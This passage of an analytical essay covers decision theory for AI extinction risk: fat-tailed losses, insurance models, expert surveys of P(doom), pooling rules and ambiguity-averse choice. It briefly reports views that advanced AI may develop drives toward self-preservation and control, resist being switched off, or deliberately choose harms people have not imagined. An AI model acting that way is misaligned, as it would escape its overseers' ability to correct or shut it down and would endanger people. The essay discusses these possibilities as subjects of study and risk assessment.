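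Survival is also weaker evidence when danger builds up slowly, because the hazard is low in the early years even if it later becomes high. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, as the side effects of growth accumulate. Suppose growth is 30 percent a year and the link between consumption and hazard is equally likely to be weak or twenty times stronger (0.0001 or 0.002 in their formula, with consumption starting at subsistence). Ten safe years raise the probability of the weak link only from 50 to 51 percent. With the constant hazards above, they raise the probability of the low hazard to 55 percent.

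### Survivors with almost nothing

AI could also leave people alive in terrible conditions. Growiec and Prettner describe a world that comes to depend on an AI, which then stops working. People cannot run the machines it built and might fall back to primitive technology amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner do not calculate the welfare of these survivors. They assume throughout that consumption never falls below subsistence, and they set utility at subsistence equal to the utility of extinction.

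Without that assumption, the original theorem holds again under constant relative risk aversion. Jones's calibration with γ = 2 gives a utility of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Extinction lowers utility from 6 to zero, while the loss from destitution grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

| Survivors' consumption, relative to today | Utility | Loss compared with extinction |
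|---|---|---|
| One half | 5 | 0.17 times |
| One seventh | 0 | the same |
| One hundredth | −93 | 16.5 times |
| One thousandth | −993 | 166.5 times |

By this formula, a 1 in 1,000 chance that survivors are left with a thousandth of today's consumption is as bad as a 17 percent chance of extinction. The loss grows without limit as survivors' consumption approaches zero, so a fat enough tail of near-extinctions would make expected utility minus infinity.

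For the tail to determine a decision to proceed or stop, it has to be fatter than Weitzman's result requires, because the decision depends on utility itself, which falls more slowly than marginal utility rises as consumption approaches zero. If the chance that consumption drops below a share c of today's is c^k, as in the last section's example, expected utility is minus infinity only when k is at or below γ − 1, instead of γ. For γ = 2, the threshold is therefore 1 instead of 2, and every exponent that Nordhaus estimated from national slumps is above 1. Weitzman's own distribution has a fat enough tail to make expected utility minus infinity for any γ above 1.

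The table is weakest at the bottom. The formula assigns no value to a life at a seventh of today's American consumption, or about $6,000 a year. Several billion people live on less and plainly want to go on living. People also die when consumption falls far enough, so no survivor can experience the lowest values. Some futures may well be worse than extinction, but the utility function provides no evidence about how much worse, because it was fitted to how Americans trade money against small risks of death. The theorem therefore applies again to near-extinction, but as in climate economics, the result depends on where the economist puts the floor.

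### Fat tails in the benefits

AI differs from climate change in that its best outcomes may be as extreme as its worst. Whether a fat tail of benefits matters depends on relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling but no floor, so extreme losses can dominate the calculation but extreme gains cannot. When γ is below 1, utility has a floor but no ceiling, so only extreme gains can dominate. Log utility (γ = 1) has neither limit, so extreme gains or losses can dominate.

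For γ below 1, the expected value of AI can be infinite even without a fat tail. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the value of a successful transition is finite only if the discount rate exceeds (1 − γ) times the growth rate. With γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 3 percent, this condition fails once growth reaches 10 percent, which is why any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in the top row of the first table. Even a one in a billion chance of such growth would make the expected value infinite. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the economy without AI also has infinite value, so the model cannot rank the two options.

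With log utility and a known growth rate, welfare is finite. It becomes infinite if beliefs about the gains have a fat enough tail. Suppose AI has a 1/2 chance of doubling consumption twice, a 1/4 chance of doubling it 4 times, a 1/8 chance of doubling it 8 times, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one doubling to the expected number, and log utility values every doubling equally, so expected utility is infinite and the planner would accept any δ below 1. If losses have an equally fat tail, expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

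This infinity is much less troublesome than the one on the downside, because a limit on wealth removes it, even if the limit is very high. If the list stops at 1,024 doublings, the expected gain is only 11 doublings, even though 1,024 doublings would multiply consumption by more than 10^300, which is physically absurd. On Jones's scale, with the value of life at 6 today, that makes the cutoff for δ about 56 percent in a simple one-period comparison. A planner with log utility is still reckless at that cutoff, but the recklessness comes from γ, and the fat tail contributes little once wealth has any limit.

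### Attempts to model large AI losses

Most work on the size of AI losses comes from insurance and finance and concerns disasters with survivors who can pay the claims. *Dark Speculation*, which has the most developed framework, represents losses as a Lévy process, a random path that combines a steady trend, small continuous fluctuations and sudden jumps, which are the catastrophes. If one type of catastrophe occurs λ times a year on average and does average damage ξ, its expected cost is λξ a year.

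*Dark Speculation* proposes a routine for estimating λ and ξ for catastrophes that have never happened. It is modelled on the terrorism scenarios that the United States government sends to insurers, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. One group writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent from cheap ingredients and spreads it through New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. An agency adds the figures to its running estimate of total risk, publishes them and commissions another story.

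The mathematical analysis compares this routine with an analyst who does not speculate and notices each imagined catastrophe only with probability π. That analyst understates the variance of losses and understates expected losses by (1 − π)λξ for each type of catastrophe. In an invented example, a $500 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance each year and π is 0.2, so the analyst misses $4 billion of expected losses a year. Speculating helps most in the early rounds, and a policymaker should continue until another round costs more than it adds in better estimates, ideas for prevention and flexibility.

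These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. The benchmark is the speculators' own estimate, so the analysis measures how much a less imaginative analyst leaves out. It doesn't show that the underwriters' numbers are right. The argument for keeping writers and underwriters apart is more interesting. Writers may frighten themselves, and independent underwriters can correct for this by giving a lurid story a probability close to zero. But this works only if underwriters judge the most extreme stories well, which is an assumption of the model.

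*Dark Speculation* also does less with fat tails than its subject suggests, because its proofs exclude fat-tailed jumps. They require jumps to have a finite average size and a moment generating function, which is the average that became infinite in Weitzman's model. The paper cites insurance research on fat-tailed jumps and holds that its framework can accommodate them, but derives no results for them. It also warns against the crudest dismal argument, in which someone imagines one scenario with an infinite loss and lets it outweigh every benefit of AI. Unlike the climate, a misaligned AI might deliberately choose harms that people have not imagined, so some of the stories may have to stay secret.

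Evidence for an actual fat tail comes mainly from cyber insurance. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) finds that a power law is plausible for losses from small cyber incidents and extends it to events costing $100 billion or more. Large events are too rare to test directly, so the extension assumes that small and large incidents follow the same distribution. The assumption might fail if an AI can attack many targets at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that losses from AI agents could become fat-tailed if developers make little effort to control extreme risks. Insurers could then no longer protect themselves by selling more policies, because their exposure to catastrophe would grow faster than their premiums.

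There is almost no data on AI catastrophes themselves from which to estimate a loss distribution. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says the only way to estimate how strongly such losses cluster is by analogy with cloud outages, faulty model releases and attacks on software suppliers. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sensibly concludes that analysts should publish tail statistics only when they can defend a loss distribution, and should otherwise report stress scenarios and bounds.

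Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, shows what can go wrong without that discipline. He writes that models of catastrophe need fat tails, but his own survival function is exponential. From a simulation based on American productivity growth, he estimates the probability of "normal" AI risks by 2100 at 0.002 to 0.006 percent. He says the probability of extinction would be significantly higher because of heavy tails, but he does not derive it. He does illustrate a bounded loss by valuing 8 billion lives at $9 million each, which comes to $72 quadrillion, or nearly 700 years of world output. Multiplying that by a small enough probability gives an ordinary sum, $1.44 trillion at his lowest estimate of 0.002 percent.

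A bounded loss can dominate the worst cases without any fat tail. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves this for attacks on the financial system. Most attackers want money and do limited damage, but some want destruction and strike shared infrastructure. If such a strike has a 1 percent chance, the average loss across the worst 1 percent of outcomes is the loss from that strike, however the profit-seekers behave. Likewise, with δ at 12 percent, the worst 12 percent of outcomes are all extinction, and better knowledge of lesser AI disasters would not change them.

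### How far one pessimistic belief can move the planner

In Weitzman's model, a belief with almost no weight can determine the decision. When extinction is the worst outcome, however, a belief can raise δ by no more than its own weight. A belief that the planner gives 1 percent weight adds at most one percentage point to δ, even if extinction is certain under that belief.

Whether one percentage point matters depends on the cutoff. Suppose 99 experts put δ at 0.1 percent and one puts it at 95 percent. The average is 1.05 percent, and nine tenths of it comes from the one pessimist. The planner still proceeds if the cutoff is 20 percent, as in the invented problem. Under Growiec and Prettner's cutoff of 0.28 percent for γ = 1.5, the planner stops, but would have proceeded without the pessimist's estimate. Something close to the dismal argument therefore still applies to a planner who has little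 to gain from AI, but it works through the average of δ and doesn't require an infinity. The invented problem shows a milder version of this effect, since the one expert of three who says 30 percent contributes 10 of the 12 points in the average.

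## Expert disagreement about the probability of extinction

Real experts disagree much more than the three in the invented problem, whose estimates ranged from 1 to 30 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both estimates. A planner who wants a single number has to decide whose estimates to count and how to combine them, and either choice can change the policy.

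### What the surveys measure

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group published the newest round in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

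The main question asked how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent. With the invented payoffs, the planner should stop if the probability is above 20 percent, and at least a quarter of these researchers gave answers above that cutoff.

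That comparison wrongly treats the answers as estimates of δ. The question covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the answers may overstate the risk of extinction. It also isn't conditional on society building advanced AI. A reader commenting on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Suppose a researcher answers 10 percent but sees an even chance that nobody ever builds advanced AI. If all the risk comes from building it, the researcher's δ is 20 percent, which equals the planner's cutoff.

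Small changes in wording also change the answers. In the 2023 round, Korzekwa and colleagues at AI Impacts used several versions of the extinction question, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance varied from 38 to 51 percent. Researchers in the 2024 round gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Forecasts that differ by 56 years on two such similar questions probably don't come from a worked-out model. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported a complaint that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to see AI as an existential threat.

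The estimates depend even more on who is asked. The table compares the AI Impacts figures with those from other groups. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
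| Audience at a Harvard event | The same, if AI develops "unimpeded" | median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | median 3% |
| Superforecasters in that tournament | The same | median 0.38% |
| AI experts, mid-2026 | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | median 62% |
| Superforecasters, mid-2026 | The same | median 70% |

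The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes much of the gap to the audience having chosen to attend. The AI Impacts sample may be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys can overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. The sample probably includes few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

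Some of those insiders have publicly given high estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss in an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interview is part of a series, and the organisation behind it says its sample is not representative because it found interviewees through its own contacts.

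The last two rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the two rows above them from the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave the lower figure for extinction and the higher one for a lesser disaster. The surveys were four years apart, but the pattern suggests that the two groups disagree less about whether AI will do serious damage than about whether that damage could kill everyone. The planner can therefore learn little about δ from estimates for lesser disasters. The same caution applies to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic.

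When the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* polled 50 Nordic researchers and other experts, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others called it low, and another group said that too little is known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Averages of the estimates leave out the last group, although the theory of ambiguity was developed to describe views like theirs.

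### Where the experts part ways

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that users can control. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. People in the other cluster expect advanced AI to act as an agent, with unprogrammed drives toward self-preservation and control.

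Safety researchers and academics were furthest apart on whether the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. The gap was almost as wide on whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, at 1.29 and 2.93. They were much closer on whether drives toward self-preservation will emerge, at 3.71 and 3.35. Many academics therefore seem to accept that an AI might resist being switched off, but still expect people to manage to switch it off.

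The least worried respondents also knew least about the literature on AI safety. In the whole sample, 63 percent either had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all seek such things as resources and their own survival, or knew only the name. Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, which is hard to reconcile with the 63 percent. Field infers that better communication should start with the basic concepts. But worry may lead people to read about safety, rather than reading about safety making them worried. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme and made up only about a tenth of the sample. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a planner could use these results to discount either side.

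In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists'. On existential risk, 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs reached incompatible conclusions, compared with 37 percent for arguments about jobs. The two sides seldom disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

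This makes it hard to settle the dispute by gathering more facts about current systems. Koçak and colleagues think evidence can in principle resolve disagreements about causes, but for some of the causal claims the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

### Whether argument brings them closer

In theory, a full exchange of views should end disagreement between experts. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must have the same estimate if they start from the same prior, reason by Bayes' rule and each know the other's current estimate (and know that the other knows theirs, and so on). Experts who still disagree after such an exchange must have started from different priors or doubt each other's reasoning.

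In practice, experts mostly still disagree after sharing their forecasts and arguments. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists did this for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds by much. A later project brought small groups of opposed experts together for months of structured discussion. Koçak and colleagues write that it "still yielded little convergence", and they interpret its results as showing that the experts disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about morals.

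More convergence would not necessarily have helped the planner. The study of 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. An expert who moves toward the group may have learned something, or may just dislike standing out. Persistent disagreement at least shows that the experts were not just conforming. It also means that the planner is unlikely to get a single δ by waiting for consensus.

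### Three ways to pool the estimates

The planner can still combine the estimates with a formula. The arithmetic mean of 1, 5 and 30 percent is 12 percent. Using the mean makes sense if the planner thinks that one of the three estimates is right and that each is equally likely to be.

Some forecasters prefer to average odds, meaning the probability of extinction divided by the probability of survival. The geometric mean of the odds for n experts is

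pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The three experts' odds are 1/99, 1/19 and 3/7. Their geometric mean is about 0.061, which corresponds to a probability of 5.8 percent. The median probability is 5 percent. Proceeding is worth 1.10 under the arithmetic mean, 1.18 under the geometric mean and 1.19 under the median, so it is better than stopping under all three.

The case for averaging odds with the geometric mean is that the planner gets the same result whether the experts' views are pooled before or after news arrives. Suppose the experts observe an accident that is twice as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as it is if AI is safe. By Bayes' rule each expert's odds double, and so does their geometric mean. If the planner instead takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the order can change the decision. Doubling the odds of the pooled 12 percent gives 21.4 percent, and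 the planner stops. Updating each expert first gives 2.0, 9.5 and 46.2 percent, with a mean of 19.2 percent, and the planner proceeds. The planner can raise the second figure to 21.4 percent by giving more weight to experts who thought the accident more likely beforehand, but then the weights are no longer equal.

Averaging odds has a weakness of its own, which appears when one expert takes an extreme view.

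| Experts' estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5.8% | 5% |
| 1%, 5%, 90% | 32% | 14.4% | 5% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 0.28% | 5% |

A very confident pessimist can push the arithmetic mean past the cutoff, while a very confident optimist barely moves it. The optimist has far more influence on the geometric mean. In the bottom row, one expert who says "one in a million" lowers the pooled risk by a factor of 20. An expert who says exactly zero would lower it to zero, whatever the others thought. In the AI Impacts data, answers run from 0 to 100 percent, and the geometric mean is undefined until someone decides how to treat those two values. The median ignores extreme answers on both sides, even if they are correct.

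The choice of formula for combining experts' answers can decide the policy. A planner with a cutoff of 15 percent would stop if they used the mean of the 2024 answers but proceed if they used the median. For questions such as next year's inflation, forecasters can choose a formula by testing which one does best on thousands of past cases, but they can't do this for extinction.

Every formula also returns a single number and throws away the disagreement that made the planner doubt the 12 percent in the first place.

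### Keeping the estimates as a set

Instead of pooling the estimates, the planner can keep a set of priors, which contains every probability distribution the planner won't rule out. In the invented problem, this set could be the three estimates or every value from 1 to 30 percent. Both sets have the same extremes, and proceeding beats stopping at one extreme but not at the other.

A set of beliefs does not determine which policy to choose. In 2014 Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed ranking one policy above another only if it does better under every reasonable belief, where the reasonable beliefs are those of the individuals and all weighted averages of them. Mudekereza (2025) observes in *Robust Social Planning* that this leaves some policies unranked relative to each other. Proceeding and stopping are two such policies, so the planner needs a further rule to choose between them,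 such as judging each option by the prior under which it does worst.

One reason to accept this complication is that nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. Experts disagree widely even about events they will live to see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent. Such forecasts can eventually be scored, but a good score on mathematics would be little evidence that the same person is right about extinction.

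Another reason is that the planner doesn't know how much of the experts' evidence overlaps. Suppose two experts both moved from 10 percent to 30 percent. If they read the same paper, the evidence supports 30 percent. If each made a separate discovery, the two discoveries together raise the odds from 1/9 to about 1.65, or a probability of 62 percent. Averaging their estimates would give 30 percent in both cases.

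*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their answers clustered around 10 percent. Since developers train such models on much the same text, which may well include reports of the surveys, the 241 answers could overlap so much that they are little more informative than a few independent ones.

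The planner also has no agreed weights for averaging the groups' estimates. Safety researchers know the arguments for danger best, and machine learning engineers know the systems best. Superforecasters know neither as well, but have a better forecasting record on other questions. In the invented problem, the average can be anywhere between 1 and 30 percent, depending on how much weight each group gets.

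The set also has a serious flaw, because a decision rule based on the worst prior depends entirely on the most pessimistic expert. If a thousand experts say 5 percent and one says 99, the mean barely changes, but the upper end of the set jumps to 99. A set built from every answer in the AI Impacts data would run from 0 to 100 percent, so the survey would not narrow the planner's range.

Somebody therefore has to decide who counts as an expert, and that person gains much of the influence that the outliers lose. Inviting only superforecasters would probably keep the whole set under the cutoff, but inviting people from AI companies' safety teams probably would not. Pooling requires the same decision, but one poorly chosen expert has less effect on an average of a thousand people.

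The planner could trim the extreme estimates. Dropping the top and bottom quarters of the 2024 answers leaves a range from 1 to 25 percent, which includes the 20 percent cutoff. Dropping the top half leaves nothing above 10 percent, and proceeding is the better choice under every remaining estimate. No principle determines how much to trim. Trimming also draws an oddly sharp line, since in the first case the planner considers 25 percent possible but rules out 26 percent.

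A set built from experts' estimates may also exclude the probability that the evidence supports. In the example of the two discoveries, both experts estimate 30 percent, so the set contains only 30 percent, although the correct figure is 62 percent. To discover this, the planner would have to ask the experts for their reasons as well as their estimates.

On balance, the set of expert probabilities is a more accurate description of what the planner knows than an average, but it is also more sensitive to the choice of experts and the trimming rule. A planner who uses a set should at least check whether the decision changes when its highest and lowest probabilities change.

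### When people also want different things

The three experts disagree about δ but value the outcomes in the same way. A planner who acts for a whole society also has to combine people's values, and in that case even a unanimous vote can be misleading.

Suppose that AI will either make human labour far more valuable or make it worthless and enrich the owners of machines. In the first case, workers gain 1 unit of utility and owners lose 3. In the second, owners gain 1 and workers lose 3. Each group is 90 percent sure that it will gain, so each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 units from proceeding with AI, and everyone votes in favour. Yet in both cases one group loses 2 units more than the other gains. The vote is unanimous only because the two groups hold contradictory beliefs, which economists call spurious unanimity.

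Expert disagreement about the probability of extinction undermines the usual way of justifying a planner's decisions. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that when people share the same beliefs but have different tastes, a planner who respects their unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle) must rank policies by a weighted sum of their utilities. Later theorists found that when beliefs differ as well, a planner generally cannot average both the beliefs and the utilities and still respect every unanimous preference. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues argued that the planner need not respect all unanimous preferences, since some are spurious, and showed that a planner who follows a weaker Pareto principle can average both.

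Mudekereza opens with experts' conflicting predictions about AI, including about extinction, and asks what happens if the planner also fears that everyone's beliefs are misspecified. His planner may use any beliefs within the range spanned by the individuals' own. To guard against error, the planner also considers models outside the chosen beliefs, but penalizes them more the further they are from those beliefs, as measured by relative entropy. The planner must follow a unanimous preference for a policy only when everyone values the possible outcomes alike and each person prefers the policy under every belief that person holds.

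The result is that the planner never aggregates. The planner adopts one individual's belief and ignores everyone else's.

Adding beliefs to the planner's set cannot raise welfare, because each one gives a pessimistic planner another starting point for finding the worst case. The set that yields the most welfare therefore contains a single belief. That belief could be an average, but Mudekereza's planner distrusts averages as statistical artefacts that carry less knowledge than the beliefs that went into them. The 12 percent in the invented problem is such an artefact, since none of the three experts believes it and no model produced it.

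Aggregation conflicts with robustness in another way. When Mudekereza requires the planner to use everything that individuals' sets have in common, the planner ends up with an average whose weights depend on the policy being judged. The planner might give more weight to the third expert when judging a rapid launch of AI and to the first when judging a slow one, and so compare the two policies using different values of δ.

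The planner again averages people's beliefs under a different Pareto principle, which covers all outcomes rather than only those that people value alike, but only if people have different tastes and some of them share at least one belief. If each person's set of beliefs also consists of all beliefs within some relative entropy of a central estimate, and the sets have exactly one belief in common, the planner adopts that belief, which is a weighted average of the central estimates.

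Suppose the second expert's central estimate is 5 percent but they would entertain anything up to 12, while the third expert's is 30 percent but they would entertain anything down to 12. The only value both accept is 12 percent, which equals an average with 72 percent of the weight on the second expert and 28 percent on the third. The second expert gets more weight because they are less willing to move. The relative entropy is 0.029 from 5 to 12 percent and 0.115 from 30 to 12 percent. Mudekereza presents such weights as respect for people's confidence in their own models. But confidence may be a poor guide to knowledge among experts on AI extinction, whose estimates include both 0 and 99 percent.

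The invented problem doesn't meet the conditions in any case, because the three experts share the same utilities. The planner would have to follow one of them. Choosing the belief that yields the most welfare, taken literally, means choosing the first expert's, since proceeding is worth most when δ is 1 percent. The planner would then guard against errors in that expert's model but give no weight to the expert who says 30 percent.

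## Deciding by the worst plausible probability or by a penalty for ambiguity

Three rules from decision theory can select an option given a set of priors, such as the range from 1 to 30 percent in the invented problem. Maxmin judges each option by the prior under which it does worst. Alpha-maxmin averages an option's worst case with its best. Smooth ambiguity averages over all the priors, but penalizes options whose expected utility varies a lot between them.

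### Maxmin expected utility

The worst-case rule got its modern form in 1989 from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. An option f is worth

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

where C is the set of priors and E_p[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if p is the right one.

The rule comes from weakening the independence axiom of expected utility, which requires that if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a coin toss between f and any third option h to a coin toss between g and h. Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might violate it. Suppose you are indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on yellow, and dislike both because you don't know the odds. If you toss a fair coin to pick the colour, your chance of winning is exactly one third, whatever the mix of black and yellow. The coin removes the ambiguity, so you may well prefer the toss to either bet,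 but independence requires you to be indifferent.

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only when h is worth the same in every state, because such an h cannot hedge anything. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that a coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either. They also keep standard requirements, such as that the ranking is complete and consistent and that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Anyone who satisfies these axioms behaves as if they had a set of priors and judged each option by the prior that is worst for it.

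In the invented problem, proceeding does worst under the third expert's estimate, where it is worth 0.875. Stopping is worth 1 under every estimate, so the planner stops. The first two experts' estimates don't affect the decision. With these payoffs, a maxmin planner stops whenever the set contains a δ above 20 percent.

Many people find this too pessimistic. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, grant that it can look "almost paranoid" to act as if nature would pick the probability out of spite. They reply that the set in the theorem is whatever set fits the person's choices, so it reflects taste as well as information and need not include every probability the evidence allows. A bolder planner who knows only that δ lies between 1 and 30 percent might act on a range of 3 to 18 percent, and would then proceed.

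That answers the objection that the rule is paranoid, but it makes the rule less useful as advice. A planner has to choose the narrower range before applying the rule, and the theorem provides no method for choosing it.

### Averaging the worst case with the best

Alpha-maxmin makes the degree of pessimism explicit. It gives the worst case a weight α between 0 and 1, and the best case the rest:

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

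Proceeding is worth 0.875 at worst and 1.2375 at best, so its value is 1.2375 − 0.3625α, where α is the weight on the worst case. This equals 1 when α is about 0.655. A planner who weights the two cases equally values proceeding at 1.06 and proceeds. One who gives the worst case twice the weight of the best values it at 0.996 and stops.

Theorists have had trouble finding axioms for this compromise. Gilboa and Marinacci report that different sets of priors, paired with different values of α, can describe the same choices. In the invented problem, even with α fixed at 0.5, ranges of 1 to 30 percent and 10 to 21 percent lead to the same decisions, because both have a midpoint of 15.5 percent. They also cite a 2011 result by Jürgen Eichberger and colleagues, who showed that when the number of possible states is finite, the leading set of axioms permits only α = 0 or α = 1. The invented problem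 has two states, extinction and survival, so those axioms do not support any value in between.

The legal scholar Daniel Farber nevertheless recommends the rule to regulators. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022), he criticises the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on risks they cannot quantify. In that guidance, then almost twenty years old, the office told agencies to present a range of scenarios but not how to build or use them. Farber names runaway AI and climate tipping points as catastrophes whose probability is hard to quantify because nothing like them has happened before.

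In his version, the responsible official decides which best and worst outcomes are plausible enough to consider, and how optimistic or pessimistic to be in weighing them. He likes the rule because it uses simple arithmetic, needs no detailed probabilities, and leaves the value judgment with an official whom legislators and journalists can hold to account. He also expects it to be less restrictive of new technology than most forms of precaution, since a very good best case favors going ahead unless α is high.

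The first two questions affect the decision more than Farber's description suggests. If the official decides that 21 percent is the worst estimate worth considering, the planner stops only if α is above 0.95, but if the official includes an expert who says 99 percent, the planner stops at any α above 0.19. Anyone trying to influence the decision would therefore do better to argue about which experts' estimates are plausible than about how pessimistic to be.

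Farber presents alpha-maxmin as one option and also describes Robust Decision Making, a technique from the RAND Corporation. Analysts run a policy through hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of simulated futures, look for conditions that make it fail, redesign it and run it again. For the overall framework, Farber would adapt the language that American agencies already use for uncertainty in environmental impact statements, partly because courts know how to interpret it. His worked example is climate change, and he does not apply any of the methods to AI.

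### A penalty for disagreement between the priors

Under maxmin, it is hard to tell a planner who knows little from one who is easily frightened, because either would act on a wide set of priors. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two. Their planner gives each prior i a weight μ_i and values an option at

V(f) = Σ μ_i × φ(E_i[u(f)]).

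The weights represent the planner's beliefs about the experts, and the function φ represents the planner's attitude to not knowing which expert is right. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as it rises, a loss of expected utility under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another.

Under the axioms, the planner can bet on which expert's prior is right. The planner follows expected utility both for these bets and for lotteries with known odds, but may be more cautious about the bets. Under the last axiom, the planner values any option as if it were a bet that pays, under each prior, what the option would be worth if that prior were true. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a manager who hears different success rates from different experts. The manager may guess that one expert has a 20 percent chance of being the best informed, but trust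 that guess less than a 20 percent chance in a lottery.

Their simplest penalty function is φ(x) = −(1/b) × e^(−bx), where b is the ambiguity coefficient. With equal weights on the three experts, and after converting back into units of utility, proceeding is worth

−(1/b) × log[(e^(−1.2375b) + e^(−1.1875b) + e^(−0.875b)) / 3].

| Ambiguity coefficient b | Value of proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|
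| 0 (expected utility) | 1.100 | Proceed |
| 2 | 1.073 | Proceed |
| 5 | 1.031 | Proceed |
| 7.6 | 1.000 | Indifferent |
| 10 | 0.978 | Stop |
| 50 | 0.897 | Stop |
| Infinite (maxmin) | 0.875 | Stop |

The planner switches from proceeding to stopping at a coefficient of about 7.6, and the value approaches the maxmin figure as the coefficient grows.

A coefficient of 7.6 represents strong ambiguity aversion, so a mildly averse planner still proceeds in the invented problem. To see how strong it is, suppose that one expert is sure humanity will survive, another is sure it will not, and the planner finds them equally credible. If survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, a planner who follows expected utility values this prospect at 0.5. A planner with a coefficient of 7.6 values it at 0.09, the same as a known 9 percent chance of survival.

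*Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) gives a second interpretation of the exponential version. The planner looks for the worst weights on the experts, but adds back a penalty for their distance from the original weights, measured by relative entropy. At the switching point, the worst-case weights are about 5, 8 and 87 percent instead of a third each, which implies a δ of 26 percent. Proceeding is worth 0.92 under those weights, and the penalty adds 0.08, which brings the total to 1.

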